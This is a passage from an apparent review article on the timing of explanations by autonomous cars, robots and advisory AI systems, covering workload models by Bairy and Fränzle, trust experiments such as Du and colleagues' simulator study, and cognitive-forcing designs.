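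The third row shows why the formula needs a combined term. Neither mismatch is worth a message by itself, but together they are.

The last row is odd because the person was going east anyway, so the message cannot improve her next move. In ordinary decision theory, information that cannot change a decision has no value, and Luebbers and colleagues themselves say that a justification is unnecessary if it does not affect action. $V(J)$ measures how surprised she is likely to be. Surprise often coincides with a benefit to her, but a designer who wants to exclude cases like the last row would have to set $\alpha$ low or add a separate check.

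The system cannot observe what the person expects, so it assumes that she expects whatever it last recommended. This is reasonable in the game, where the drones are her only source of information about the treasure. But if the new path in the second row appears on her screen without a justification, the system will from then on treat her as having accepted it, and may send no message when she reaches the turn. A series of changes, each too small to trigger a message, could take her far from her original route.

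To test the timing, Luebbers and colleagues showed videos of three 21-turn games to ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. The videos paused at moments when a justification could appear, and the students rated from 1 to 5 how useful one would be.

| Timing | Justifications | Mean usefulness | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 | 1.47 |
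| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 | 1.31 |
| Calculated | 5 | 4.16 | 0.74 |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative, because both games had five justifications and only the choice of moments differed. The average for the game with a justification every turn is harder to interpret. It covers 21 messages, so it will be low if most turns are uneventful, even if those messages include all the most useful ones, and it doesn't measure how tiresome the others are. So the test supports the choice of moments better than it supports speaking rarely. It was also small, and the students watched the games instead of playing them. A later experiment with 91 people compared different contents and used the calculated timing throughout, so it didn't test the timing further.

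Other work uses a similar gap but assigns no penalty to sending a message. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) adds an algorithm to the robot's reasoning cycle that flags actions likely to surprise the user, and treats these as the moments to explain. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) addresses how much to say. The robot compares its model of the task, $P_R$, with its estimate of the user's model of it, $P_R^H$, and communicates the fewest planned actions that bring the difference below a threshold, $|P_R - P_R^H| < \theta$. Both approaches can identify a surprising stop at a green light, but neither accounts for the few seconds the passenger has to take in the message.

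### Forecasting workload at the green light

Bairy and Fränzle put those seconds at the centre of their 2024 paper. Their car decides once a second whether to tell the passenger why it is going to stop. To predict whether she will start looking for a reason herself, they use SEEV, a model of attention that Wickens and colleagues developed for pilots in a cockpit. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value:

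$$P(A) = S - Ef + Ex \cdot V$$

$P(A)$ is the probability that a person pays attention to something. Salience $S$ is how noticeable new information about it would be, and $Ef$ is the physical effort of perceiving it. Expectancy $Ex$ reflects how soon she expects new information, and $V$ is what she expects to gain from it (this $V$ is unrelated to $V(J)$). The scene at the intersection is short and has only one thing to watch, so Bairy and Fränzle treat $S - Ef$ as a constant $c$ and $V$ as another constant. Expectancy grows by a fixed amount every second, so the passenger becomes steadily more likely to look around.

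They then assign a workload to everything that can happen in a second:

| Situation | Assumed workload |
| --- | --- |
| The car is silent and the passenger looks for a reason | 0.4 |
| The car is silent and she does not look | 0.2 |
| The car explains | 0.3 |
| She has the explanation and the event is still to come | 0.1 |
| She needs no explanation | 0 |

Suppose that $c$ is 0.1, $V$ is 0.5 and expectancy has risen to 0.4 (again, invented values). The attention formula gives a probability of attention of $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. With the earlier numbers, the average penalty for one second of silence is then $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.26$.

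The whole model is a Markov decision process, in which one side chooses actions and chance determines what follows. Here the car chooses whether to speak, while chance determines whether the passenger looks around. The calculation begins at the event and works backwards, and at each second it compares the cost of speaking with the expected cost of waiting. If the event is $k$ seconds from the start and the current time is $n$, speaking costs

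$$C(E) + (k - n) \cdot C_{\text{after}}$$

where $C(E)$ is the 0.3 for taking in the explanation and $C_{\text{after}}$ is the 0.1 for each remaining second. With three seconds left, this comes to $0.3 + 3 \times 0.1 = 0.6$.

The cost of waiting is 0.4 or 0.2 for the current second, depending on whether she looks around, plus the expected cost of what follows. Bairy and Fränzle also include a probability each second, $P(\text{not\_critical})$, that she no longer needs an explanation because she has worked it out or the situation has resolved.

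For horizons between 5 and 15 seconds, the best moment to explain is three seconds before the event. A car with ten seconds' notice of the stop should therefore wait seven seconds before explaining. With shorter notice, the best moment moves closer to the event: two seconds before it on a four-second horizon, and one second before it on a three-second horizon. If the event is less than two seconds away, explaining early does not reduce workload. For horizons of 16 seconds or more, the best plan under the model is to explain twice, first at two seconds after the start and again at three seconds before the event. The calculation takes less than a second on horizons of up to 20 seconds, so a car could run it while driving.

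### How much the three seconds depend on hidden numbers

Readers can check some of these results but cannot recompute them. The printed minimum workloads match the formula for speaking in every row but one. In that row, the horizon is five seconds and the best moment is two seconds from the start. This leaves three seconds, so the minimum workload should be 0.6, but the printed value is 0.5.

Finding the best moment also requires calculating the cost of waiting, but the paper gives no values for $P(\text{not\_critical})$, the growth of expectancy, $V$ or $c$. It also doesn't state what happens if the car reaches the intersection without having given the explanation. The second explanation on long horizons is hard to derive too, because in the printed model a passenger who has received the explanation keeps it until the event. Forgetting might be the reason for a second explanation, since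 Bairy and Fränzle mention that later events can displace an early one from working memory, but the cost table has no entry for forgetting.

The missing probability matters because waiting helps only if the need for an explanation might disappear in the meantime. If the passenger were certain to need one, each second of waiting would lose at least 0.2 and gain only 0.1, so a car that was going to explain at all should explain immediately.

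A simplified version of the model shows how sensitive the result is. Assume that the car must speak by the time it stops and that the passenger never looks around. Let $p$ be the chance that her need for an explanation disappears within a second. With four seconds left, speaking costs 0.7, while waiting a second and then speaking costs

$$0.2 + (1 - p) \times 0.6$$

Waiting is better if $p$ is above 1/6. With three seconds left, the same comparison is between 0.6 and $0.2 + (1 - p) \times 0.5$, and waiting is better only if $p$ is above 1/5. So the car speaks three seconds before the stop if $p$ is between about 17 and 20 per cent. If $p$ were 10 per cent, the best moment to speak would be about eight seconds before the stop, and at 30 per cent it would be one second before. The full model also includes attention, which makes waiting worse, so these percentages don't carry over to it. Even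 so, there is little reason to treat three seconds as a general fact about passengers.

The workload costs are no more certain. Bairy and Fränzle call them "educated guesses" that serve to demonstrate the technique, and they planned experiments with psychologists to replace them. The general finding that the best moment is neither as early nor as late as possible seems more likely to hold with better numbers.

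Workload may not be the right thing to minimise. Schwammberger and colleagues want explanations to reduce risk in traffic conflicts, where avoiding a collision is worth an extra moment of the driver's effort.

### The coin game

*Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025), by a larger group that included both researchers, tested the three-second result with people. Seventeen people with an average age of about 45 completed a computer game in a university's city-centre shop. In the first part, a colour word appeared and players pressed the arrow key assigned to it while a shaking arrow served as a distraction. Average times ranged from 1.2 seconds for the up key to 3.16 seconds for the down key. In the second part, players moved an avatar between three lanes to collect coins. A word such as "red" appeared for two seconds to indicate which coins to collect, and players then had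 nine seconds to collect them. They reacted after 2.58 seconds on average.

The closeness of 2.58 to 3 is weak support for the model, though Bairy and colleagues take it as validation. The model predicts the moment that minimises a passenger's workload, while the coin game measured how long people take to act on an instruction. A passenger whose car stops at a green light doesn't have to act at all. The word "red" also doesn't explain anything, and a sentence about an emergency vehicle would take longer to read or hear. The reaction time may include some waiting for a suitable coin.

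Every player received the cues on the same schedule, so the study also could not test what matters most, whether three seconds' notice is better than one or six. An average is too low even as an estimate of the minimum notice people need, since some players will have needed longer. The players rated their workload on a standard questionnaire only once, at the end, so those ratings can't replace the guessed workload values for a second of searching or a second of listening. Bairy and colleagues acknowledge that the game lacks the complexity and the stakes of a real drive, and present single words as a baseline for later work on richer explanations.

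### Several explanations and several passengers

The model becomes more complicated when the car learns the reason in stages. Bairy and Fränzle's 2023 paper considers a car that cannot yet tell a cyclist from a deer and assumes that it finds out halfway through the remaining time. They found that on horizons of up to nine seconds, the car should give a single explanation, normally when it knows what the hazard is. On horizons of ten seconds or more, it should announce the hazard two seconds after the start and identify it three seconds before reaching it.

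The early message looks attractive because a partial explanation costs half as much to take in as a full one, and only 0.05 for each second afterwards. Over a ten-second horizon, the total is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 8 \times 0.05 = 0.55$. However, the table of costs omits the searching that a partial explanation may set off. If "there is something on the road" makes her scan the verge for eight seconds, the true cost could be several times higher, and waiting might be better.

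*Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, extends the approach to explanations given in several steps and to cars that explain themselves to several people at once. With more than one passenger, the best moment may differ from person to person. Someone who has already seen the ambulance has to make the effort to listen and gains nothing, while the person beside her may be getting nervous. Adding up everyone's workload could let three relaxed passengers keep the car silent at the expense of one anxious passenger, so a designer might prefer to limit the highest individual workload or send the explanation to individual phones.

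### Explaining as one action among several

In the cases so far, the system has already chosen its behaviour and only has to decide whether to explain it. In a self-adaptive system, which changes its own configuration while running, explaining can compete with other actions for time. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) considers a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site with requests until it stops working. A human operator can help with the defence and may do so better if they understand the system's goal, but explaining it delays the response. The planning software therefore treats explaining as a possible step in the defence and uses a probabilistic model to calculate whether including it improves the expected outcome.

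As an invented example, suppose that a successful defence is worth 10 and that the delay for an explanation lowers the expected value by 2. A new operator succeeds 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 90 per cent with one. Explaining is worthwhile because the expected value is $0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7$ with an explanation and 6 without. An experienced operator who improves only from 85 to 90 per cent should get no explanation, because the expected value would fall from 8.5 to 7. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020), a project report on this research, names the operator's capability and the cost of the explanation as the two things the decision depends on.

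A companion paper, *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020), describes an operator who supervises the system and steps in when a decision looks questionable. Explaining a decision then carries a further risk, even if the explanation takes no time, because the operator may judge badly and override a decision that was right. The workload model for the car does not include this risk, because its passenger never intervenes.

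Research on robot planning adds the option of acting in a way that needs less explanation. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes "balanced plans", which minimise the combined cost of the robot's actions, of communicating an explanation and of whatever still puzzles the observer. The communication cost should ideally include the user's difficulty in understanding the message. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) shows the trade-off in an example with a robot and a blocked corridor. When a message cost 1, the robot took its own best route and explained it. When a message cost 100, it switched to plans that might not be the best on their own, including one in which its physical actions also informed the human. A car has to give way to an ambulance whatever the cost of explaining it, but it might be able to slow down earlier, making the stop less abrupt and giving the passenger more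 time to see the reason.

Rakow, Hajnorouzi and Bairy (2023), in *What to tell when?*, propose choosing an explanation's content and timing together. They give three examples of a car that slows down. When it brakes for a deer, there is almost no time to explain. When it slows for a bad road on the way to work, the driver already knows about the road. When it slows for a carnival procession, excited children in the car take up the driver's attention, so the explanation needs the right level of detail.

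Rakow and colleagues treat the choice of when to explain as a game between the information system and its surroundings, which include a model of the driver. The modelled driver can be in different modes. A tired driver, for example, reacts slowly and accepts less information at a time. Long boredom can make the driver tired, and new information or events on the road can also change the mode. What the driver sees and hears competes with the information the system provides. In the model, the system has beliefs about what the driver believes, but a busy driver is assumed not to think about what the system believes. Software would then search for a strategy that lets the driver reach her goals, with safety as the first priority.

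This would happen at design time, to compare possible versions of a system. Rakow and colleagues plan to derive several simplified driver models from existing psychological ones and play the same game against each. They expect that some scores will be hard to compare, for instance if one model indicates a high workload and another a good mood. The paper is a proposal and contains no results.

### The missing model of the addressee

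Rakow and colleagues consider human factors the central challenge of their game, and they are also the central challenge for the other methods. The treasure-hunt system represents a person only by the last recommendation she received. The car uses a probability of attention that rises at a fixed rate, and the website needs an accurate measure of its operator's skill. An error in any of these can produce a confident but badly timed explanation. If the passenger starts to worry sooner than the car's model predicts, the car will wait too long every time, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the mistake.

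The benefit of an explanation also depends on what the person can do with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses this for people who receive a prediction from an AI model. Someone who knows how the model's predictions relate to the facts, but uses that knowledge poorly under time pressure, can use an explanation to judge whether a prediction is right. A person without that knowledge cannot judge either the prediction or the explanation, and needs direct information about the facts, such as how likely the prediction is to be correct. A timing rule that assigns both people the same benefit will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

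One response is to learn about the person receiving the explanation during the interaction. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) presents a system that estimates a person's expertise, cognitive load, attentiveness and cooperativeness, and updates these estimates from their feedback. It also tracks how uncertain the estimates are, whereas earlier systems put people into fixed categories.

Another approach is to let a language model decide when to explain. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model receives a short description of what a self-driving taxi is doing and the scene around it, and decides whether to explain. Its instructions are to explain only if the current action clearly conflicts with or delays what the passenger asked for, and does so for a clear safety reason. It should stay silent if the action is ordinary or neutral with respect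 to the request.

This approach needs no table of workload costs, but it uses the passenger's request in place of her expectations. If she has asked for a comfortable ride and the taxi brakes gently at a green light, the stop is consistent with her request, so the instructions favour giving no explanation, even though she may be puzzled. A system that learns from feedback could correct this over several rides, but at her first unexpected stop she has given none, so the taxi has to rely on assumptions about passengers in general.

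## Experiments with machines that act

Researchers can test such assumptions by changing when a machine explains itself and measuring how people respond. The best-known result is that people trust a self-driving car more when it explains an action before taking it. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, one of the researchers behind this result, argued in the DBusiness report *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing* that explanations promote trust only if they come before the car acts, and that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much". The evidence for both parts of this claim is weaker than his wording suggests, and much of it comes from one experiment.

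### Seven seconds before or one second after

*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 32 people, with an average age of 27, in a driving simulator built around a real Nissan. The car did all the driving, and nobody could take over the controls. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes. On one drive the car gave no explanation. On another it spoke seven seconds before it acted, for example "Emergency vehicle approaching. Stopping." On a third it spoke within a second after acting. On the fourth it announced its plan and seven seconds later asked the person to approve or refuse it.

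After each drive, people rated their trust in the car on a seven-point scale, including how competent, predictable and dependable it seemed. Trust was highest when the car explained in advance. The difference from late explanations was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$, the probability of a difference at least this large if timing had no effect). The printed test statistics imply that the type of drive accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in trust that remains after removing differences between people. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives. Workload was lowest on average with advance explanations, but chance could easily explain this. The experiment tested only one lead time, seven seconds, so it cannot show whether that is better or worse than the three seconds that Bairy and Fränzle calculated.

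Du and colleagues conclude that people also preferred a car that explained in advance to one that explained afterwards, but the only significant differences they list are between explaining in advance and either staying silent or asking permission. Preference correlated so closely with trust (0.78) that it hardly counts as a separate finding.

A bigger problem is that each drive had its own events:

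| Drive | What the car did |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | rerouted around roadworks; slowed behind a swerving vehicle; changed lanes for a parked police car |
| Explanation before | slowed behind an oversized vehicle; rerouted around heavy traffic; stopped for a police car with its siren on |
| Explanation after | changed lanes for a parked police car; changed lanes around a truck that had stopped abruptly; rerouted around a hazard |
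| Permission request | asked to pull over for a police car with its siren on; asked to reroute because of unclear lane markings; asked to slow for a vehicle with hazard lights |

The drive with late explanations had two lane changes, and the drive with advance explanations had none. An unexpected lane change might lower trust whatever explanation the car gives. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but this doesn't remove the problem, because each drive always had the same events. They could have rotated the events among the drives, although it is hard to see how a car could announce a truck's abrupt stop seven seconds in advance.

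At the end of the session, people also ranked the four drives by how much they trusted the car. Advance explanations and permission requests both ranked well above silence and late explanations. This was the clearest result of the experiment, but the ranking form labelled each drive by its timing, for example "Information provided after events", so some people may have ranked what sounded trustworthy instead of what they had experienced. This could also explain why permission requests ranked so well, even though people had rated them below advance explanations straight after the drive.

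The second part of Robert's claim, that late explanations do little, rests on the lack of a significant difference. When Du and colleagues averaged the two drives with explanations, trust was not significantly higher than on the silent drive ($p = 0.48$). They calculated that 32 people gave them a 92 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Late explanations can help in other settings. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) reports two online studies in which a total of 600 people watched a robot fail at a task and then heard either an explanation or nothing. The explanation improved how people perceived one of the two robots, Furhat.

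### Other experiments cited for the claim

In *Explanations and Expectations*, Haspiel, Du and colleagues (2018) reported preliminary results from eight people who took the same four types of drive in the same simulator. Trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 with advance explanations and 5.6 on each of the other drives. None of the differences was significant, and the researchers explicitly drew no conclusions. The two papers share most of their authors and nearly all of their design, so the eight people may well be an early part of the later sample. Counting the papers as two independent confirmations would be a mistake.

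*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) cites this small study for the finding that earlier explanations lead to higher understanding, but Haspiel and colleagues measured trust, workload, anxiety and preference, not understanding. Cruz and colleagues also list explanations one second before and seven seconds after the action, when the explanations were actually given seven seconds before and within one second after.

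An earlier and larger experiment, *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), tested what a car should tell its driver. In it, 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself when something unexpected appeared, such as a jaywalker. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both messages in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing. The experiment did not test explanations given after the car had braked.

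Students who heard the reason rated the car higher on an index made up of the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". They averaged 24.3, compared with 21.4 for those who did not hear it, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. The index is closer to a measure of general opinion of the car, though Koo and colleagues treat it as a measure of trust.

They also compared six aspects of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs, and only one differed significantly. Students who heard just "Car is braking" drove off the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, while those who also heard the reason did so 1.1 times. The difference is large, about 1.3 standard deviations, but with six measures there is a fair chance that one will differ by luck. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only what the car is doing encourages drivers to leave responsibility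 to the car.

The students who heard both the action and the reason drove best but seem to have felt worst. Koo and colleagues think hearing both was too much to take in at once. This result needs some caution because the paper reports it inconsistently. It gives $p < 0.001$, but the printed test statistic corresponds to $p \approx 0.02$. Higher scores are supposed to mean more positive feelings, yet the group described as least positive has the highest printed score.

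Du and colleagues cite two more experiments in which explanations given in advance improved attitudes to the car. They contrast these with an experiment in which the car asked the driver to take over and gave the reason afterwards. Drivers who received reasons felt they understood the system and its requests better, but they did not trust it more, and their trust fell after one request, caused by roadworks. Du and colleagues attribute the lack of any gain in trust to timing. But a request to take over also shows the driver that the car has reached its limits, and a good reason might confirm this however early the car gives it. Comparing separate experiments cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

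*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Intelligent User Interfaces* (Ruijten, Terken and Chandramouli, 2018) compared a graphical interface with a conversational one that followed rules of good conversation. Timing did not vary, but average trust was 3.70 with the graphical interface and 4.46 with the conversational one. This difference is a little over half a standard deviation, similar to the one in Koo's experiment. People also found the conversational car more intelligent, likeable and human. The way a car talks can therefore change trust ratings, so an experiment on timing has to keep it the same in all conditions. Du and colleagues did this by using one neutral voice and similar wording throughout.

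### An unwelcome action announced in advance

The main evidence against the claim comes from *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (Stange and Kopp, 2021), an online study that used videos of Pepper, a humanoid social robot, behaving in an undesirable way. Pepper explained itself unprompted, either before or after the behaviour. Stange and Kopp registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as the expected one.

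Stange and Kopp had expected explaining first to help, but people found the robot's behaviour less desirable when the explanation came first. In exploratory analyses, people also felt less uncertain about what would happen next, but they felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it. Because the finding about trust is exploratory, it is weaker evidence than the finding about desirability. The study also tested only undesirable behaviour, so it does not show that advance explanations reduce trust in general.

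Stange and Kopp (2020), in *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations*, found that explanations could make a robot's behaviour seem more understandable and more desirable. They worked best when they gave both the robot's action and the reason for it, such as a need or a strategy.

### Announcing a failure before it happens

The results of another robot experiment suggest the opposite. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy, a tray for gearbox parts. A person interfered by emptying the screw bin, moving it, or placing the caddy out of reach.

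The first version of the robot reported only that it could not complete its task. After a step failed, the second version named that step, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The third version checked its assumptions as it worked, for example that the caddy was within reach. When an assumption no longer held, it announced the problem and what it would be unable to do, before attempting the step. Every participant saw all three versions, each with a different kind of interference.

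| | Failure report only | Explanation after failing | Explanation before failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Identified the cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Preferred this version | 7 people | 49 people | 127 people |

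Explaining before the failure instead of afterward raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation. The gain in understanding was more impressive, particularly for the caddy. Better understanding also has practical value, because someone who thinks the robot cannot see the caddy may adjust the camera when they should move the caddy closer.

However, LeMasurier and colleagues varied both the content and the timing of the explanation. The early message included the actual cause, while the late one included only the failed step. People will identify a cause more often if the robot has just told them what it is. A fourth version, in which the robot failed first and then gave the actual cause, would have separated the effects of content and timing.

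What the robot said seems to have affected how people rated its timing. The first two versions spoke at the same point, after the failure, yet people rated the timing of the more informative one 0.59 points higher. The early version gained another 1.17 points, some of which may be due to its better content. One viewer complained that the robot stood still for quite a while and then gave no explanation. Another accepted a delay from the early version because the robot might be trying to solve the problem itself. People may therefore tolerate a longer wait if they think the robot is using the time well.

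### Why the results might differ

One possible reason is risk. Du and colleagues argue that an advance explanation gives people time to prepare, so the car is less likely to startle them. This matters more in a moving car than in a video of a robot. But if advance explanations raised trust by reducing fear, anxiety should have fallen too, and it did not. The experiment may not have been frightening enough to show this effect. Average anxiety was 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, which left little room for it to fall, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator removes much of the danger.

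Whether the person can still intervene may also explain the difference. An announcement that nobody can act on may mainly remind people that they have no say, which would fit the lower sense of control in Stange and Kopp's study. But the passengers in Du's experiment could not intervene either, and they trusted the car more when it spoke first. Giving them a veto did not improve on this. They rated a car that asked for permission as less intelligent than one that simply announced its plan ($p = 0.041$), and Du and colleagues suggest that it may have seemed unable to decide for itself. However, all the car's proposals were sensible, so the veto was of little use. It would be much more useful against a robot that is about to do something unwelcome, but none of these experiments tested a veto in that situation.

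Software agents that show a plan and wait for approval resemble the car that asked for permission. The main question is whether users notice mistakes in the plan. Du's experiment didn't test this, because the car's proposals contained no mistakes. LeMasurier and colleagues came closer by asking people to diagnose a problem, but the robot had already detected and described it. Finding a wrong step in a plan that the agent presents as correct is harder, because the explanation doesn't point to the error and may make the step look reasonable. A summary after the action could reveal what went wrong, but by then the agent may have sent an email or deleted a file.

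The most plausible reason for the difference is that some behaviour is only surprising, while some is unwelcome. Du and colleagues chose actions that were unexpected but reasonable. Once passengers know that a police car is approaching, they can see that stopping is right. In a study of household robots, Wang and colleagues also found that people wanted explanations more when an action surprised them more. Explaining an undesirable action can make it unsurprising, but people will still dislike it. An explanation given beforehand may even make the action look deliberate, while one given afterwards can serve as an excuse.

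Stange (2022) supports part of this account in *Tell Me Why (and What)! Self-Explanations for Autonomous Social Robot Behavior*, concluding that the benefits of a robot's explanations vary with the desirability of the behaviour and with the content and timing of the explanation. Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust*, distinguish building trust from maintaining and restoring it. An explanation after an unwelcome act would be an attempt to restore trust, which differs from preparing a passenger for a sensible manoeuvre.

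The robot with the screws doesn't fit this account well, since a failure is also unwelcome and people still preferred to hear about it early. This might be because few people would think the robot meant to fail, and because a co-worker who hears early that the bin is empty can refill it. If so, advance explanations would work worst for actions that are unwelcome, deliberate and impossible to stop. To test this, researchers would need to vary timing and desirability in the same experiment, with and without the chance to veto the action.

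The stop at the green light is surprising but reasonable, so an advance explanation will probably help. Du's drive with advance explanations included a similar event, in which the car pulled over for a police car with its siren on. But the experiment measured trust over a whole drive, so it cannot show how much that one explanation contributed.

### Trust, feelings and performance

Higher trust is an improvement only if the machine is trustworthy. Du and colleagues told people beforehand that the car could drive safely on its own, and in the simulator it always acted sensibly. They did not test whether people would also trust a faulty car more if it confidently announced its mistaken actions seven seconds before taking them.

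In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) put 39 people in a virtual-reality car whose perception system sometimes misidentified other road users, for example by taking a van for a bus. Some explanations were detailed enough to reveal these errors, and others were vague enough to hide them all. Passengers became more anxious when detailed explanations revealed the errors, but they felt no safer with vague explanations than with detailed ones that revealed only a few errors. A designer who measured only comfort might choose to hide the errors, although remote operators and engineers could use information about them to step in or improve the system.

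Ratings can also improve without a change in what people know. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information to drivers who had to take over, plus a version with no display. Among the 225 online participants, the displays received better subjective ratings, but abstract information did not improve how well people understood the traffic situation. That understanding matters more than ratings for a driver who may have to steer within seconds. Koo's experiment suggests that feelings and performance can even move in opposite directions, since the message that people apparently liked least went with the best lane keeping.

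Short sessions also limit what these experiments can show. In Du's experiment, each person experienced only twelve events, and the car explained nine of them. Every event was still fairly new, so a spoken explanation could easily seem useful. An hour in a simulator is too short to show when people would tire of the same message or stop listening.

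## Experiments with systems that advise

The cars and robots in those experiments acted on their own decisions. Many other AI systems only give advice and leave the decision to a person, such as a doctor who reads a scan using software that suggests a diagnosis. Timing can then vary in two ways, because the system can explain its advice before or after giving it, and the doctor can see the advice and explanation before or after she forms her own opinion. Experimenters can also check whether her final decision was right, and they learn more from that than from whether she trusts the software.

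### Liking, agreement and appropriate reliance

An explanation can make people like a system more, trust it more, or agree with it more often. These effects don't guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) count justified mistrust as a good result of an explanation because it shows people which tasks they should not leave to the machine.

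An invented example shows how misleading agreement can be. Software advises a doctor on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right 80 times. Without explanations, she follows 65 of the right recommendations and 5 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other 15 wrong ones, so 80 of her decisions are right. With explanations, she follows 72 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones, so only 74 of her decisions are right. Her agreement with the software has risen from 70 to 90 per cent, and she may well like it more, but her decisions have become worse.

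Researchers can measure appropriate reliance by recording a person's decision before and after she sees the advice. Ideally, she switches whenever she was wrong and the system was right, and never switches when she was right and the system was wrong.

### Explaining before or after the advice

Researchers studied the order of advice and explanation long before current AI, in expert systems like MYCIN. *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, by Dhaliwal and Benbasat, describes this order with the terms "feedforward" and "feedback", taken from theories of learning. Feedforward explanations come before the advice, typically while the user is entering data, and describe in general how the system relates its inputs to each other. Feedback explanations come after the advice and explain that particular result. The two differ in content as well as timing, so comparing them cannot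 isolate the effect of timing.

In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (Dhaliwal, 1993), 80 novices and experts made financial judgments with an expert system. They used feedback explanations significantly more than feedforward ones. They were also more interested in why and how the system had asked or concluded something than in its overall strategy. Experts used about the same proportion of the explanations as novices but preferred different types. Participants used the most explanations when they partly agreed with the system, and the fewest when they agreed almost completely or hardly at all.

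People who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgments but did not rate the system as more useful. People who used more feedforward explanations rated it as more useful but were no more accurate. A designer who relied on user ratings would therefore choose feedforward explanations, which were not linked to greater accuracy. The result is partly correlational because participants decided how many explanations to read, and careful people may both read more and judge better.

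In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) varied when 303 people received explanations from an AI system whose performance was either biased or unbiased. Participants reported how well their trust matched what the system deserved (their perceived trust calibration), how well they understood the system, and how satisfied they were with it. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the system was biased, while explanations afterwards appeared more favourable when it was unbiased. Explaining both before and after tended to raise perceived trust calibration in either case, but it raised concerns about repetition.

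This is hard to turn into a design rule, because designers who know their system is biased have better options than changing when it gives the explanation. If they don't know, explaining twice looks safer. But perceived calibration differs from appropriate reliance, because a person can feel certain that she trusts a system as much as it deserves and still follow it when it is wrong.

### Making people decide first, wait or ask

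Timing also concerns the person's own judgment. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which uses tools as simple as a checklist to interrupt quick judgments when someone is making a decision.

The experiment compared three forcing designs with two ordinary designs and one without AI. The first forcing design made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, then let them change their answer. The second displayed the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. The third showed the suggestion and explanation only if people clicked a button. Both ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed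 a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.

The 199 online participants saw photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The AI was simulated and gave the right advice on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so people could catch the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

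These are the results for finding the right ingredient to replace:

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people who had no AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing made no significant difference over all questions, because a loss on questions with right advice seems to have offset the gain on questions with wrong advice. If a quarter of the questions had wrong advice, the averages imply that people who saw everything immediately were correct on about $(56 - 0.25 \times 8)/0.75 = 72$ per cent of the other questions, compared with about $(57 - 0.25 \times 27)/0.75 = 67$ per cent for people with forcing.

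On these rough numbers, forcing adds 19 points when the AI is wrong and subtracts 5 when it is right, so it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance. Still, a designer should compare how much harm each kind of mistake does before adding delays to a system that is nearly always right.

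The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives little guidance on which to use. The 30-second wait is less practical than the other two, however, because it relied on a false message. A real system would have to keep deceiving users or tell them that the delay was deliberate.

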